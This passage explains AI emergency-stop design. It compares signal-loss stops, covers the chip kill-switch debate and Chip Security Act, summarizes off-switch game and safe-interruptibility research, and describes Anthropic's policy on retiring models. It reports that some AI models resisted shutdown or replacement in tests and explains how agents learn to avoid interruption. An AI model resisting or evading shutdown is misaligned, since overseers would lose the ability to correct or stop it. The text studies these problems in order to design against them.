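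Checking 150 records works for common faults, but it will almost certainly miss a fault that makes the agent ruin only one record in 10,000. When a fault is rare but very harmful, the decision to restart has to rest on evidence that the repair addresses the cause.

### Stops that act when a signal ends

Most emergency stops work by sending the system a signal to halt. The alternative is to send a regular "keep running" signal and have the system stop when that signal ends, as with the data-center chip that Mark Nitzberg proposed.

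| Event | Stop that needs a signal | Stop that acts when a signal ends |
|---|---|---|
| The connection fails when there is no danger | The system keeps running | False trigger |
| The connection fails during a real danger | Missed trigger | The system stops |
| An intruder forges the signal | False trigger | The system keeps running when it should stop |

Whether the second design is worthwhile depends mostly on why the connection would fail. In the earlier example, the danger from the AI model is present on 1 day in 10,000, and a pause costs $1 million and prevents $500 million of harm. If the connection fails four times a year and is down for 0.1% of the time in total, false triggers from a stop that acts when the signal ends would cost about $4 million a year.

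If connection failures are unrelated to the danger, the two will almost never coincide, and the design will prevent only about $18,000 a year in harm that an ordinary stop would have missed. But if the danger always cuts the connection, for instance because an intruder disables it first, the design will prevent about $18 million a year in such harm. It therefore makes sense mainly against an intruder or an AI system that would try to block the stop.

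Waiting for several missed signals before stopping reduces false triggers. With one signal a minute and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing each, a system that stops at the first loss would stop about 526 times a year. If it waited for three losses in a row, it would stop about once in 1,900 years, provided the losses are independent. A cut cable blocks every signal, so waiting helps with brief glitches but not with long outages. It also delays the stop by two minutes in a real emergency.

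### Switches in AI chips

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposes building any kill switch into them. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a switch would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers", and notes that Nvidia's chips also run medical scanners and air-traffic radar. It compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read private messages. Researchers found flaws in it that could have let others tamper with the system.

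Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, since customers abroad may not buy chips that the US government can turn off. Part of the argument is about secret controls, but a law could require a switch that everyone knows about. A rule limited to large data centers would leave out most scanners and radar systems. The objection about a single point of failure is harder to answer. If one organization sent the "keep running" signal to every AI chip, a fault there could stop them all at once, and a thief who stole its digital keys could keep dangerous systems running.

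Congress is considering a milder measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, to prevent smuggling to China. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill, quotes a clause that bars interpreting it as requiring a kill switch. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, which opposes the bill, points to a different clause. In the Senate version, that clause tells two government departments to study ways to modify how illegally acquired chips work, and the article says such modifications would amount to a kill switch. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a study isn't a requirement but could lead to one.

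The two sides also disagree about whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't comment, and Foster has nothing from it in writing. His account covers only tracking, and a chip that can report its location can't necessarily be switched off remotely. In November the bill was one of three chip measures that Congress might add to its annual defense bill, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026).

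### AI systems that can predict their own shutdown

Unlike a factory machine, an AI system might anticipate the use of its stop button. Some AI models have resisted shutdown or replacement in tests. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a well-designed system should shut down safely when told to, neither block nor cause the shutdown, and otherwise do its job well.

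*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known theoretical result on this. It models a robot that aims to do whatever is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act immediately and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to either approve it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a person who knows what they want will approve the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The robot does better by letting the person keep the off switch, because the person knows whether the action is good and the robot doesn't.

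People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability m, waiting is worth 6 − 10m, so it is the best option only when m is below 40%. This threshold is lower when the robot is more confident. If it is 95% sure that its action is good, waiting is better only when m is below 5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that it would be irresponsible to offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car.

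The robot's incentive to allow shutdown disappears if the switch works at random, because the robot then learns nothing about its action from being shut down. This gives designers another reason to reduce false triggers. In the theory, the more often people stop a system for no reason, the more it gains by avoiding the stop, much as a factory worker gains more by bypassing a guard that keeps stopping the machine.

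The robot may also know things that the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that is about to run some code to delete files. Only the user knows whether the computer has the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely:

| Computer | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
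|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should approve only on the new system, and the average result is 1. The assistant does better, averaging 1.75, if it runs old code without asking, since the worst result is only −1, and asks about new code, which could crash the computer. Under the best strategy, the assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking the user, even when the user is perfectly rational.

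If the assistant reports which kind of code it has, the user can approve exactly the right cases, the average rises to 2, and the assistant can always wait. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the user only somewhat more information, or allowing only limited communication, can make the assistant defer less often.

A different problem comes up when a system learns from being interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, imagine a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner would rather it brought in the boxes.

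"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes making a robot learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Some standard learning methods, such as Q-learning, already do this. Q-learning judges an action by the best step that could follow it, so a forced shutdown doesn't lower its estimate. Another method, Sarsa, uses the step that actually followed, so it learns to avoid interruptions, but a simple change fixes this. With either method, the robot also has to ignore some interruptions early on, or it may never explore enough to learn the task.

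These results are a useful guide to incentives, but they don't guarantee that a current AI model will accept a shutdown. The off-switch game assumes a system that wants only what the person wants, and Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers chose the right reward. Their robot also resumes work after each interruption, so the proof applies to pauses but not to deletion.

### Keeping retired models

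Anthropic has published a document describing the character and values it wants its AI model Claude to have. In it, the company asks Claude not to resist a legitimate pause by lying, sabotage or escape, though Claude may object openly. Anthropic argues that accepting a pause loses little if Claude's values are good and could prevent a disaster if they are bad.

Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights also covers unreleased models that it uses heavily itself. Besides the hope of preventing misbehavior by models that face replacement, Anthropic gives three reasons for changing how it retires models:

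- Some users value a particular model even after a better one comes out.
- Researchers can still learn from old models.
- Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which the company calls the most speculative reason.

Anthropic also interviews models before it retires them. In a trial of this process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who had become attached to particular models. One model's answers can't show how others would behave, and Anthropic hasn't promised to act on models' requests.

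Anthropic tells Claude that retirement may be more like "a pause" than "a definite ending", since the company could bring a model back, except in extreme cases such as a legal duty to delete the weights.
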